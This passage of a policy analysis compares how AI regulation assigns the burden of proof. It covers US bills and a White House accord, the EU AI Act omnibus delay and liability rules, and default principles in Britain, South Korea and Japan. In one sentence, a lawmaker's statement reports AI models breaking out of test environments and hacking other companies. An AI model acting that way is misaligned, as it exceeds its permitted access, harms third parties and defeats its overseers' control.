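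A draft bill by Anthropic put the heaviest burden of proof on the government. Politico published a leaked copy on October 16. Outside evaluators would assess AI companies, but the evaluators would certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what makes a model safe. To block a model, the department would have to petition a federal court with its own detailed case that the model was dangerous. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators.

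American courts defer much more to regulators in ordinary safety cases, such as those over OSHA's chemical limits. Anthropic's procedure looks more like the *Freedman* test for film censors, which Daniel Bernstein used to challenge the encryption rules.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, because it would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending one on grounds of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the judge would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. Counting the harm of restricting a safe system without having to count the harm of allowing a dangerous one would raise the standard of proof regardless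 of the evidence.

Making officials go to court is a reasonable safeguard because an administration could use a licensing power to punish a company it disliked, and Anthropic had already been in that kind of fight. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought this explained the draft. He believed Anthropic was more worried about enforcement against itself than about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone. But a court could protect companies from abuse and still weigh both kinds of harm. Hashim also says the draft has good provisions on security and on AI that automates AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that the company would revise it.

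### Approval before release

The strongest proposals came after the November elections. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organizations would do the testing. The approval requirement resembles the license that Altman proposed in 2023 but no longer advocated by 2025. Hashim and colleagues think the act would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law. If so, it would change less for companies than it appears to, and they would gain a published procedure.

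The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before release or internal use, and models would have to meet government standards. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people, which seems to spare an injured person from proving that the company was careless.

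The draft would also give CAISI powers that extend beyond individual model releases. It could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to forbid fully automated AI research. Emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most other provisions would take effect after 18 months, which would be mid-2028 if Congress passed the draft in January 2027.

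The table applies the five questions to the main bills.

| Question | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Release goes ahead once the developer has published its documents | Release goes ahead | No release without approval | No release of a model that fails federal standards |
| Who brings evidence | The developer and its auditors; the government for an emergency order | The government, to block a model | The developer, through independent verifiers | Government evaluators working inside the company |
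| How strong | Precautions must make benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Enough to persuade a judge, who also weighs harm to the developer | Enough for the regulator to approve | Standards set by the government; a serious and immediate danger for emergency powers |
| Who judges | Licensed assessors, with the Commerce Department above them | A federal court | The Commerce Department's new regulator | The Commerce Department |
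| How long it lasts | Yearly audits and yearly review of the federal requirements | Until Congress changes the law | Each model needs its own approval | Tests before each internal or external deployment |

### Leadership as a reason for rules

Supporters of these measures also often appealed to American leadership. Trump's June order opens with the claim that the United States leads the world because it refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The draft he cancelled to protect the American lead opened the same way. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented the signed version as a way to keep the country "the global leader in AI innovation". Anthropic called the order an important step in strengthening that leadership.

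Obernolte also said that the Great American AI Act "ensures the United States continues to lead the world in AI", ArcaMax reported. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by his office, one supporter insisted that America must lead, and Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised uniform standards over a "fifty-state patchwork".

A uniform rule could help American companies by cutting legal costs. Security requirements could also protect the American lead by making it harder for rivals to steal models instead of building their own. The claim that audits and incident reports speed up development is harder to support, and Obernolte offered no evidence for it. The sponsors appear to have invoked American leadership mainly to reassure colleagues who might otherwise have cited it against them, and in doing so they accepted the political burden of answering that objection.

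The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act mostly ignored the competitiveness argument. None of the three mentioned China or an AI race in the announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs objected that companies were writing their own rules while their models broke out of test environments and hacked other companies. Maloy said that developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before a system goes into wide use, which in effect places the burden of production on the company.

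Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups, ranging from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, had argued similarly in a letter to Senate leaders on September 16. They agreed that American AI companies are "global leaders in innovation" but said the companies could not be trusted to set safety rules. They asked for mandatory audits and government standards. Their evidence included incidents and whistleblower accounts from that summer, so they no longer had to rely on predictions.

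### The call to slow down

In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed Pacing the Frontier, a statement asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call, according to the December Axios article *AI leaders beg*. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) welcomed that the largest companies were "clamoring for regulation" and wanted Congress to require independent monitors inside all of them.

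Trump refused to slow development. Instead, on September 29, the White House issued another executive order and a voluntary accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Vice President JD Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

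Trump also formed a "Super Intelligence Force" to oversee the effort, CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). On December 3, its chairs and the companies set deadlines for four goals of a "nonbinding accord", according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes Semafor. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, and deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The accord calls for companies to produce evidence, as the FRONTIER Act would require. But a company that missed a deadline would not break any law, and the companies choose their own auditors.

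In November Amodei published a more detailed plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. It would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

The argument from rivalry with China is strongest against the waiting period. Unlike a review of a finished model, a wait before a model is allowed to help build its successor could delay every later model too. If a company built four much stronger models in a row and lost the full 60 to 90 days each time, it would end up 8 to 12 months behind where it would otherwise have been, which is more than the average American lead. The actual loss would be smaller, since researchers could keep working with their older models,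 and Chinese developers who learn from American models might slow down as well. Still, supporters of repeated waits have to address competition with China, which supporters of a single 30-day review hardly need to do.

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Hawley had raised the same danger in 2023. A captured regulator might, for example, impose costs that only large companies can afford. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this concern because its toughest duties apply only to companies with billions of dollars in revenue and spending, so startups would be exempt from them. Large companies could also obtain rules too weak to bother them, though Sacks did not make this argument. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI said that under Anthropic's leaked draft, auditors would compete to offer companies the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Amodei's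 plan is stricter than that draft, so Anthropic's proposals are mixed evidence that it wants weak rules.

### After the elections

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

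The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. According to an analysis in Transformer, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although AI seemed to have decided few races. Hashim and colleagues found it striking that the MONITOR Act, the revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act all leave stronger state laws in force. A year earlier, the main fight in Washington had been over how to block those laws.

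The president can still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so supporters would need many Republicans. The SAFE AI Act has one so far. Moran, the Texas Republican behind the incident reporting bill, argued in an essay for Transformer that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let America move fast. Republican lawmakers seem more likely to accept a duty to report or submit to audits than a rule that makes developers wait for approval of a model.

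## The European Union and the justification of delay

The American bills would create new rules, whereas the European Union (EU) already had a law, the AI Act of 2024. Most of its duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier a new law postponed the strictest of them by a year or more. Supporters of the delay often appealed to European competitiveness, so the case is a good test of who must justify removing or delaying a rule that a legislature has already passed.

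### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and classes others as high-risk. High-risk systems include AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices, and software for sensitive decisions about people, such as hiring and credit. Before selling one, the provider (the company that develops it) must manage its risks, check the quality of its data and make sure people can oversee it. The provider must also write technical documentation to "demonstrate that the high-risk AI system complies" with the requirements.

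The provider then carries out a conformity assessment, a formal check against those requirements. It usually does this itself for software that makes sensitive decisions. Some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and many products need a check by a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has designated. No government agency approves the system before sale, but national authorities can later demand the documents, fine the provider or order the system off the market. The provider therefore bears the burden of proof, although in most cases it is also the first to assess its own evidence.

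The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. Officials presume that a model poses a systemic risk, meaning a danger of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides whether to accept the argument. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, but they do not need permission to release them. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the 2026 law did not postpone them.

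### From leadership to competitiveness

European officials at first presented the Act as an advantage in itself. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, still says the law "positions Europe to play a leading role globally". The theory was that customers would trust European AI and other countries would copy the rules.

In September 2024, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, published a report on Europe's economy that the Commission had requested. He called slow growth an "existential challenge" and compared Europe unfavorably with the United States and China. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, quotes his warning that excessive regulation "can hinder the competitiveness of EU companies compared to other blocs". Draghi also blamed fragmented markets, scarce investment and expensive energy.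 A year later he proposed pausing the AI Act's high-risk stage until Europe better understood its drawbacks. His proposal would delay the rules until someone had shown that those drawbacks were acceptable.

The Commission turned the diagnosis into targets in its Competitiveness Compass of January 2025, a five-year economic plan. It promised to cut companies' administrative burden by at least 25 percent, and small companies' by at least 35 percent. Such targets put political pressure on existing rules, because officials must find something to cut before they know whether any particular rule is excessive. The Commission then began to propose "omnibus" laws, which each amend several existing ones. By then American senators and executives were also citing Europe as a warning, as they did at the Senate hearing of May 2025.

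The European argument was mostly about market share, but the AI Act binds every company that sells AI in the EU, including American and Chinese ones, so a delay also relieves European firms' foreign competitors. According to Niestadt, the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, supported the omnibus but said that simplification alone "will not reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technologies". Supporters of the competitiveness argument can reply that the fixed costs of compliance weigh more on small firms, and that European firms tend to sell more of their products at home. Scholars disagree about whether the Act slows innovation, and nobody could measure the effect of the high-risk rules because they had never applied.

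### What the omnibus changed

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the digital omnibus on AI. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) opens with the Commission's plan to strengthen competitiveness and lighten regulatory burdens. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on a final version in June 2026. That version, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July.

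| Duty | AI Act of 2024 | Commission's proposal | Law now in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules for sensitive decisions | From 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirms that standards or other support are ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in products | From 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after that confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | From 2 August 2028 |
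| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 December 2026 |
| Teaching staff about AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Governments encourage companies to do it | Companies must support it but need not guarantee any level |
| Registering systems that a provider judges not to be high-risk despite their sensitive use | Required | Removed | Required, with a shorter form |
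| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

Lawmakers removed less than the Commission had proposed, keeping the registration duty that consumer groups, doctors and data protection authorities had defended. But in places they went further. For example, they moved AI in machinery out of the AI Act's main regime and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. The delay for marking AI-generated content does not cover the Act's other transparency duties, such as those for deepfakes, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

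The 16-month delay for sensitive decisions, which ends in December 2027, can permanently exempt products that reach the market during that period. The high-risk rules do not apply to a system already on the market when they start, unless its design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring program in November 2027 can therefore keep selling that version indefinitely without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but systems for private employers have no such deadline.

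Both sides criticized the proposals. The consumer organization BEUC said that they went far beyond targeted changes. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, wrote that Brussels had mostly gained time and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real", because the excessive demands on high-risk systems remained. Raposo is right that most of the requirements survived, but the delay is more than cosmetic for a person whom an exempt program rejects for a job.

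### Who had to justify the delay

The high-risk rules would have started on 2 August 2026 if nobody had acted, so supporters of the delay had to win majorities in Parliament and among the governments, which they did. But a majority can act without much evidence. The EU's main safeguard against that is the Commission's Better Regulation rules, which normally require an impact assessment, a study comparing the effects of different options, before the Commission proposes a law with significant effects. These rules apply to proposals that weaken a law as well as those that create one, so the Commission bears the burden of production in both cases.

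The Commission prepared no impact assessment for the AI omnibus. It wrote that the amendments were "technical in nature" and that there were no options to compare meaningfully. The second claim is hard to accept, because interested groups were proposing several options. As Niestadt recounts, telecommunications companies wanted the high-risk rules to start a year after standards were ready, the Computer & Communications Industry Association wanted fixed dates, and nongovernmental organizations saw no need to change the timetable. Lawmakers eventually chose fixed dates. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* concludes that the wider package makes substantive changes without properly assessing their effects.

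A Commission staff paper estimated that the proposed changes to the AI Act could save companies up to €429.5 million a year. More than half of that came from ending the duty to teach staff about AI, a duty that lawmakers softened but kept. The new timetable accounted for €68 million to €204 million. The Commission's proposal gave no comparable figure for lost protection. The Commission expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the omnibus would not alter which systems the Act covered or what it required of them. But a requirement protects nobody before it takes effect, so the Commission in effect counted more than a year of missing protection as harmless. In terms of the earlier threshold calculation, it estimated the cost of restricting a safe system but left out the harm of allowing a dangerous one.

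### The Ombudsman's findings

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, investigates complaints about EU institutions but cannot overturn their decisions. On 25 November 2025, six days after the Commission proposed the AI omnibus, she found maladministration in the Commission's preparation of three other sets of proposals, on companies' sustainability duties, migrant smuggling and farm policy. Her *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025) did not cover AI, but the sustainability case is similar to the AI omnibus because in both the Commission wanted to postpone and simplify duties that companies would soon have to meet.

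The Commission skipped the impact assessment for the sustainability law because competitiveness was a matter of "critical urgency". Officials used competitiveness to excuse themselves from producing evidence, directly shifting the burden of production. Anjinho found that the Commission's own website and papers called simplification a "priority", which she did not consider the same as an emergency. The only record of the decision to skip the assessment was an e-mail that gave no reason. Commission departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the draft. In the farm case, the Commission published its supporting evidence seven months after the law had passed.

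The Commission replied that its Better Regulation rules are not legally binding and allow exceptions for urgent cases, that it had discretion to decide what was urgent, and that it had gathered enough evidence by other means. It pointed to Draghi's report and said that companies needed relief before the new duties began. That is a reasonable argument for acting quickly, since a company that has already paid to comply gains little from a later reprieve. But those duties were in laws that the EU had already adopted, so the Commission knew when they would begin, which makes urgency a weak excuse for having no study.

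In April 2026 the Commission listed four considerations for deciding whether a proposal is urgent: a shock or crisis, the consequences of not acting, legal deadlines, and a "political context creating a need for urgent action". Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, closed the cases in June. In her *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026), she found the last consideration too vague and worried that urgent lawmaking could become the norm. Even a strict definition of urgency would not have affected the AI omnibus, because the Commission skipped that assessment, saying the changes were technical.

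Courts are unlikely to demand more evidence. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice upheld a firearms law that the Commission had proposed without an impact assessment, because lawmakers had enough other information. The duty to justify a delay with evidence is therefore largely political. In Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025), Francine Cunningham, regulatory and public affairs director at the law firm Bird & Bird, predicted resistance to the digital omnibus, partly because the procedure bypassed the usual assessments. The resistance changed some of the omnibus's contents but did not lead to the missing impact assessment.

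### Standards that were not ready

The Commission's strongest defense of the delay was practical. European standards bodies were late in turning the Act's general requirements, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, into technical specifications. A system that follows an official standard is presumed to comply, which largely settles how strong the provider's evidence has to be. Many member states had also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the Act, and Euronews reported that notified bodies could not start work without those authorities.

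The missing standards were a serious obstacle for some companies. A provider of facial recognition software that has no standard to follow must go to a notified body. If no notified body exists either, the provider cannot lawfully sell its system, however safe it is. A rule meant to require evidence would then work as a ban, and opponents of pre-release approval for frontier models raise the same objection. The provider of a hiring program, however, assesses its own product and may do so without an official standard. The missing standards made that assessment more expensive and its result less certain, but they did not prevent it. Lawmakers could have kept the documentation duty for such systems and postponed only the outside checks.

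In the preamble, lawmakers wrote that the missing standards and authorities risked raising costs in a way that "does not justify maintaining their initial date of application". They treated the existing date as needing justification. Only one of the preamble's 47 paragraphs mentions competitiveness, and it concerns future standards for companies that must comply with two sets of rules. Competitiveness was prominent in the Commission's presentation of the omnibus, but the legislature's stated reason for the delay was that governments and standards bodies were unprepared.

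Under American drug law, a company has to wait if the FDA is slow to review its drug, whereas the omnibus let companies go on selling AI systems without a conformity assessment when public authorities and standards bodies were slow.

The Commission originally proposed that the rules start once it confirmed that support was available, or on set latest dates if it had not. Lawmakers rejected this and wrote the latest dates into the law as the start dates. This gave companies certainty but ruled out an earlier start. In return, the rules will begin whether or not the standards are ready, and another postponement will require another law.

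The table applies the five questions to high-risk systems before and after the omnibus, and to the largest general-purpose models.

| Question | High-risk systems, AI Act of 2024 | High-risk systems after the omnibus | Largest general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | No sale without a conformity assessment, from August 2026 or August 2027 | Sale goes ahead without one until December 2027 or August 2028; unchanged systems already on sale usually stay exempt | Release goes ahead |
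| Who brings evidence | The provider | The provider, once the rules start; more companies may use a simplified form | The developer |
| How strong | Enough to demonstrate compliance; following an official standard creates a presumption | The same, though the Commission may let equivalent product rules replace some requirements | Systemic risks assessed and reduced; no fixed limit |
| Who judges | Usually the provider, sometimes a notified body, then national authorities | The same, with the Commission's AI Office supervising more systems | The developer, then the Commission |
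| How long it lasts | Until the provider substantially changes the system; a notified body's certificate expires after four or five years | The same, once the rules start | For as long as the model is on the market |

### Presumptions in court

The burden of proof is most literal in a lawsuit. In most European countries, an injured person who sues for negligence has to prove that someone was at fault and that the fault caused the harm. Proving causation can be very hard with AI, because even experts may be unable to explain why a system produced a particular output.

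The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make that step easier. A court would have presumed that a company's fault caused the AI system's output if the following conditions held:

- the company had broken a legal duty meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- it was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the output;
- the injured person had shown that the output caused the harm.

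The company could have rebutted the presumption. For high-risk systems, it could also have avoided the presumption by showing that the injured person had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. For other systems, the presumption would have applied only if the court found proof excessively difficult. Courts could also have ordered providers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, and could have presumed a breach of duty if a provider refused.

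In February 2025 the Commission announced in its yearly work programme that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, saying that it foresaw no agreement and would consider whether to propose something else. It did not cite competitiveness as a reason, though the programme as a whole promised a simpler and faster Union. Days later, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told the Financial Times that the withdrawal was part of an effort to boost competitiveness by cutting red tape, and denied that it was a response to American pressure. Both explanations could be true, since governments may have been unwilling to agree because they feared for their companies. It is unclear which mattered more. Axel Voss, the German conservative steering the proposal through Parliament, objected to the withdrawal, so at least some lawmakers still wanted to negotiate.

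The new Product Liability Directive survived because the EU had already adopted it in October 2024. It updates a 1985 law that makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if the manufacturers were not careless, and it explicitly covers software, including AI. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several presumptions, all of which the manufacturer can rebut, make this easier. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. It must presume the causal link if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show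 that a defect or a causal link is likely.

These presumptions are in some ways stronger than the ones the Commission abandoned, because claimants do not have to show fault, but they cover fewer kinds of harm. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so a patient injured by faulty diagnostic software can use them, but a job applicant rejected by a biased program cannot. The withdrawn proposal could have helped the applicant if national law allowed a claim. Competitiveness is a weaker objection to the surviving directive, because foreign companies cannot easily escape it. When the maker is abroad, an importer or a European representative can be liable.

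Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Product Liability Directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. The omnibus delays the AI Act's high-risk requirements for AI in medical devices until August 2028. Without the delay, a patient could have relied on a breach of those requirements to make a court presume a defect under the directive. Until the requirements apply, the patient will have to point to a breach of another safety law or use another of the directive's presumptions.

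## Default principles in Britain, South Korea, Japan, India and China

The European Union needed a new law to postpone duties it had already adopted, whereas some other governments have tried to decide in advance what officials should do when they are unsure about a technology. South Korean legislators put such a principle into an AI bill and later removed it, India's government adopted one as guidance, and Britain has a general one for most of its regulators. Japan and China have no such principle in their AI rules, but both softened those rules before adopting them.

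### Britain's growth duty

The Deregulation Act 2015 requires more than 50 British regulators to "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth". They must also consider the importance of acting proportionately and only when needed. The duty took effect in 2017, and in 2024 ministers extended it to the regulators of communications, energy and water.

The legal effect is modest. A regulator that wants to restrict an AI product must consider growth, but it may still decide that safety matters more, and a court would mainly check that it had considered growth. The government's guidance rules out pursuing growth at the expense of necessary protections. The act does not mention foreign rivals.

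In finance, competitiveness does appear in the operative text of British law. Since 2023, the country's two main financial regulators have had a legal objective to support the economy's "international competitiveness" and growth. This objective ranks below their main ones, such as protecting consumers, so it should matter only when two options protect consumers about equally well.

Ministers can put more pressure on regulators than the statute does. In January 2025 the government replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, which polices mergers and monopolies, because it wanted the agency to focus more on growth. The new interim chair had run Amazon's British business. The agency's legal duties had not changed, but other regulators could see that their leaders might have to defend restrictions to ministers as well as to judges.

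Britain has no general AI law. In 2023 the Conservative government published principles for existing regulators to apply to AI without new legislation. A year later it set conditions for binding rules on the most capable models, including that existing safeguards were no longer enough and that ministers had identified a targeted remedy. Supporters of a law therefore had to show both that there was a problem and that they knew how to fix it.

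Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. Ministers planned to turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that they had delayed the bill, partly to align with the Trump administration and partly because they worried that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. By the end of 2025 they had not published a bill. Their worry was about attracting American investment and had little to do with China. Over the same period the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, a change that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* treats as part of an international retreat from the language of safety.

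The British government has moved faster on relaxing rules. In January 2025 its AI Opportunities Action Plan suggested a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" that could license pilot products and override sector rules. In October ministers consulted on a milder version, the AI Growth Lab, in which companies would test products in fields such as health care and transport while officials temporarily relaxed specific regulations. Ministers said some protections, including safety provisions and workers' rights, would not be relaxed. In the Lab, a company would have to identify the rule blocking its product, and a supervised trial would then produce evidence for keeping or changing that rule.

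### South Korea's deleted clause

In February 2023 a subcommittee of South Korea's National Assembly approved an AI bill with a principle of "permit first, regulate later". The bill generally allowed companies to release AI products, but let officials restrict those that threatened people's lives, safety or rights, or public order. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea*, report that the minutes show little debate on the main issues. They are activists who campaigned against the clause, but their account is the most detailed in English.

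Supporters in industry and government argued that AI was still at an early stage, so the country should first strengthen its companies against foreign competitors and add rules on risk later. Byoung-il Oh, one of the activists, summarizes this argument in an article for APC, an international network of civil society groups. But a legislator also used foreign competition as an argument for a bill on companies' liability. The bill's stated reasons, in Digital Policy Alert's translation, *Bill on Artificial Intelligence Liability* (2023), describe AI as "a top policy task for national survival" and cite the investments of Europe, the United States and China and the laws they were preparing.

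Critics objected that the permit-first bill promoted industry without giving companies any responsibility for the risks. In August 2023 the National Human Rights Commission, a state body, urged the Assembly to delete the principle and to provide for human rights impact assessments. Four civil society groups argued in a 2024 opinion on the AI bills that if the government waits until companies have built a harmful kind of system, the companies will resist a ban, and the money they spent on the system will have been wasted. The groups were objecting to the absence of any list of forbidden uses, but their argument applies to any rule that postpones regulation until after release.

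The science ministry, which was steering the bill, removed the clause but did not add the duties that critics wanted. According to Chang and colleagues, the ministry privately told companies that it had "minimally incorporated" the objections. The bill still lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024. IAPP says worries about generative AI and deepfakes had delayed it.

Two of the 11 bills pending that October included the clause again. Legislators merged 19 bills into one that omitted it, and the Assembly passed the merged bill on 26 December 2024, during the president's impeachment over his declaration of martial law. This was the second time the clause had failed, although no party had campaigned against it.

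The principle's removal changed less than it might seem, because a similar one has applied to Korean rulemaking in general since 2019. Under the Framework Act on Administrative Regulations, officials who write rules for new technologies are to give priority to certain methods, one of which is to impose no duties before release and add them afterward if necessary. The act gives companies no right to release a product, but it can still affect AI rules because the AI law leaves many details to decrees, which officials write.

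### What the Korean act requires

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its first article, in CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists "strengthening national competitiveness" among the law's purposes, along with protecting human rights and dignity. The competitiveness goal also appears in the provisions on government plans and support for industry, but not in the articles that impose duties on companies.

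Those duties are strictest for "high-impact" AI, systems that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights in fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* explains that a company must check in advance whether its system is high-impact and may ask the ministry to confirm the answer. If the system is high-impact, the company must manage the risks, be able to explain results as far as the technology allows, provide human oversight and keep records of what it did. It need only "endeavor" to assess the effects on fundamental rights, but public agencies must give priority to products that have had such an assessment.

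A company therefore has to produce evidence, but it does not need approval before release. If the ministry suspects a violation, it can inspect the company and order it to correct the problem. Chang and colleagues point out that a company that neglects its high-impact duties can be fined only after it also ignores such an order. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000.

The act has a separate safety duty for very large models, whose developers must identify and reduce risks and report the results to the ministry. Digital Today reported that the duty applies only to models that were trained with at least 10^26 operations, use state-of-the-art technology, and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on fundamental rights. The last condition is partly circular, because someone must recognize the risk before the developer has to look for risks. A developer could avoid the duty by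 arguing that nobody has shown the risk, much as OSHA's opponents did with benzene. A threshold based only on training operations would not have this weakness.

### The Korean grace period

After the act passed, the competitiveness argument shifted from what the act contained to when it should apply. Oh writes that President Trump's return and the success of China's DeepSeek led Korean companies to demand further deregulation. Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* reports that speakers at a parliamentary hearing in February 2025 called for a grace period of two or three years. One lawmaker proposed delaying the law until January 2029. Another proposal would have suspended some of the duties on companies, and the Human Rights Commission asked the Assembly to treat it with caution, according to MLex's *South Korea rights commission supports regulatory provisions in AI law*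 (2025).

*South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), an assessment for the Stimson Center, a think tank, cites a December 2025 survey in which 98 percent of 101 AI startups did not feel ready to comply with the law. The ministry had published its first draft of the detailed rules only that September, after missing a June deadline, and the meaning of "high-impact" was still unclear. Startups had good reason to worry about duties they could not yet identify, though the survey was likely to find such worries because a startup association ran it. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by ITIF, an American think tank that favors light regulation, asked for a narrower definition so that the law would cover only systems that create new problems.

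The government compromised by promising at least one year without fines in the science ministry's November 2025 announcement, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence*. Lee attributes the decision partly to the delays in Europe. The EU postponed the duties themselves, whereas Korean companies have had to comply since January 2026 but are not fined if they don't. The ministry can still investigate and order corrections. Evidence from the first year could show which duties are workable, provided that companies try to comply without the threat of a fine.

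The promised year ends in January 2027, and "at least" leaves the ministry free to extend it. Lee recommends phasing in the penalties instead, and raising them, since $20,000 is a small sum for a large company. Meanwhile the Assembly has concentrated on the parts of the law that promote industry. *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the act's first amendment strengthened support for innovation and prepared for artificial general intelligence. The official table of contents from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) shows three articles inserted since the act was first passed, all in the chapter on promoting the AI industry. The ministry has also begun an early review of the whole act with companies, academics and civil society, according to MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes*.

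### Japan's duties without penalties

In February 2024 a working group of Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party proposed that the government designate developers of the most powerful models, require them to test for dangerous abilities and report to the state, and penalize those that refused. The law that parliament passed in May 2025 imposes none of these duties.

Japan's Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of AI-related Technology mostly places duties on the government. It sets up a headquarters under the prime minister and requires a national AI plan. Companies must cooperate with government measures, but the act sets no penalty for refusing. Officials can study cases in which AI has violated people's rights and then give companies guidance or advice. Other laws, such as those on copyright and defamation, still apply.

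The act's basic principles include keeping the ability to do AI research in Japan and making the industry more competitive internationally. The government justified the law by saying that Japan was behind in developing and using AI and that many of its citizens were anxious about the technology. It saw reassuring them as a way to increase use, so safety and competitiveness supported the same policy. The plan the cabinet adopted in December 2025 aims to make Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI.

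This act does not authorize officials to forbid a product, so nobody has to prove anything under it. The weakness became visible in January 2026, when xAI's chatbot, Grok, was producing sexualized images of real people. The minister for AI asked X, the social network that hosts Grok, for improvements and said that the government would consider legal measures if none came, but those measures would have had to rest on another law. A request may be enough for a company that cares about its reputation in Japan, but it is a weak tool against other companies.

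### India's tie-breaking rule

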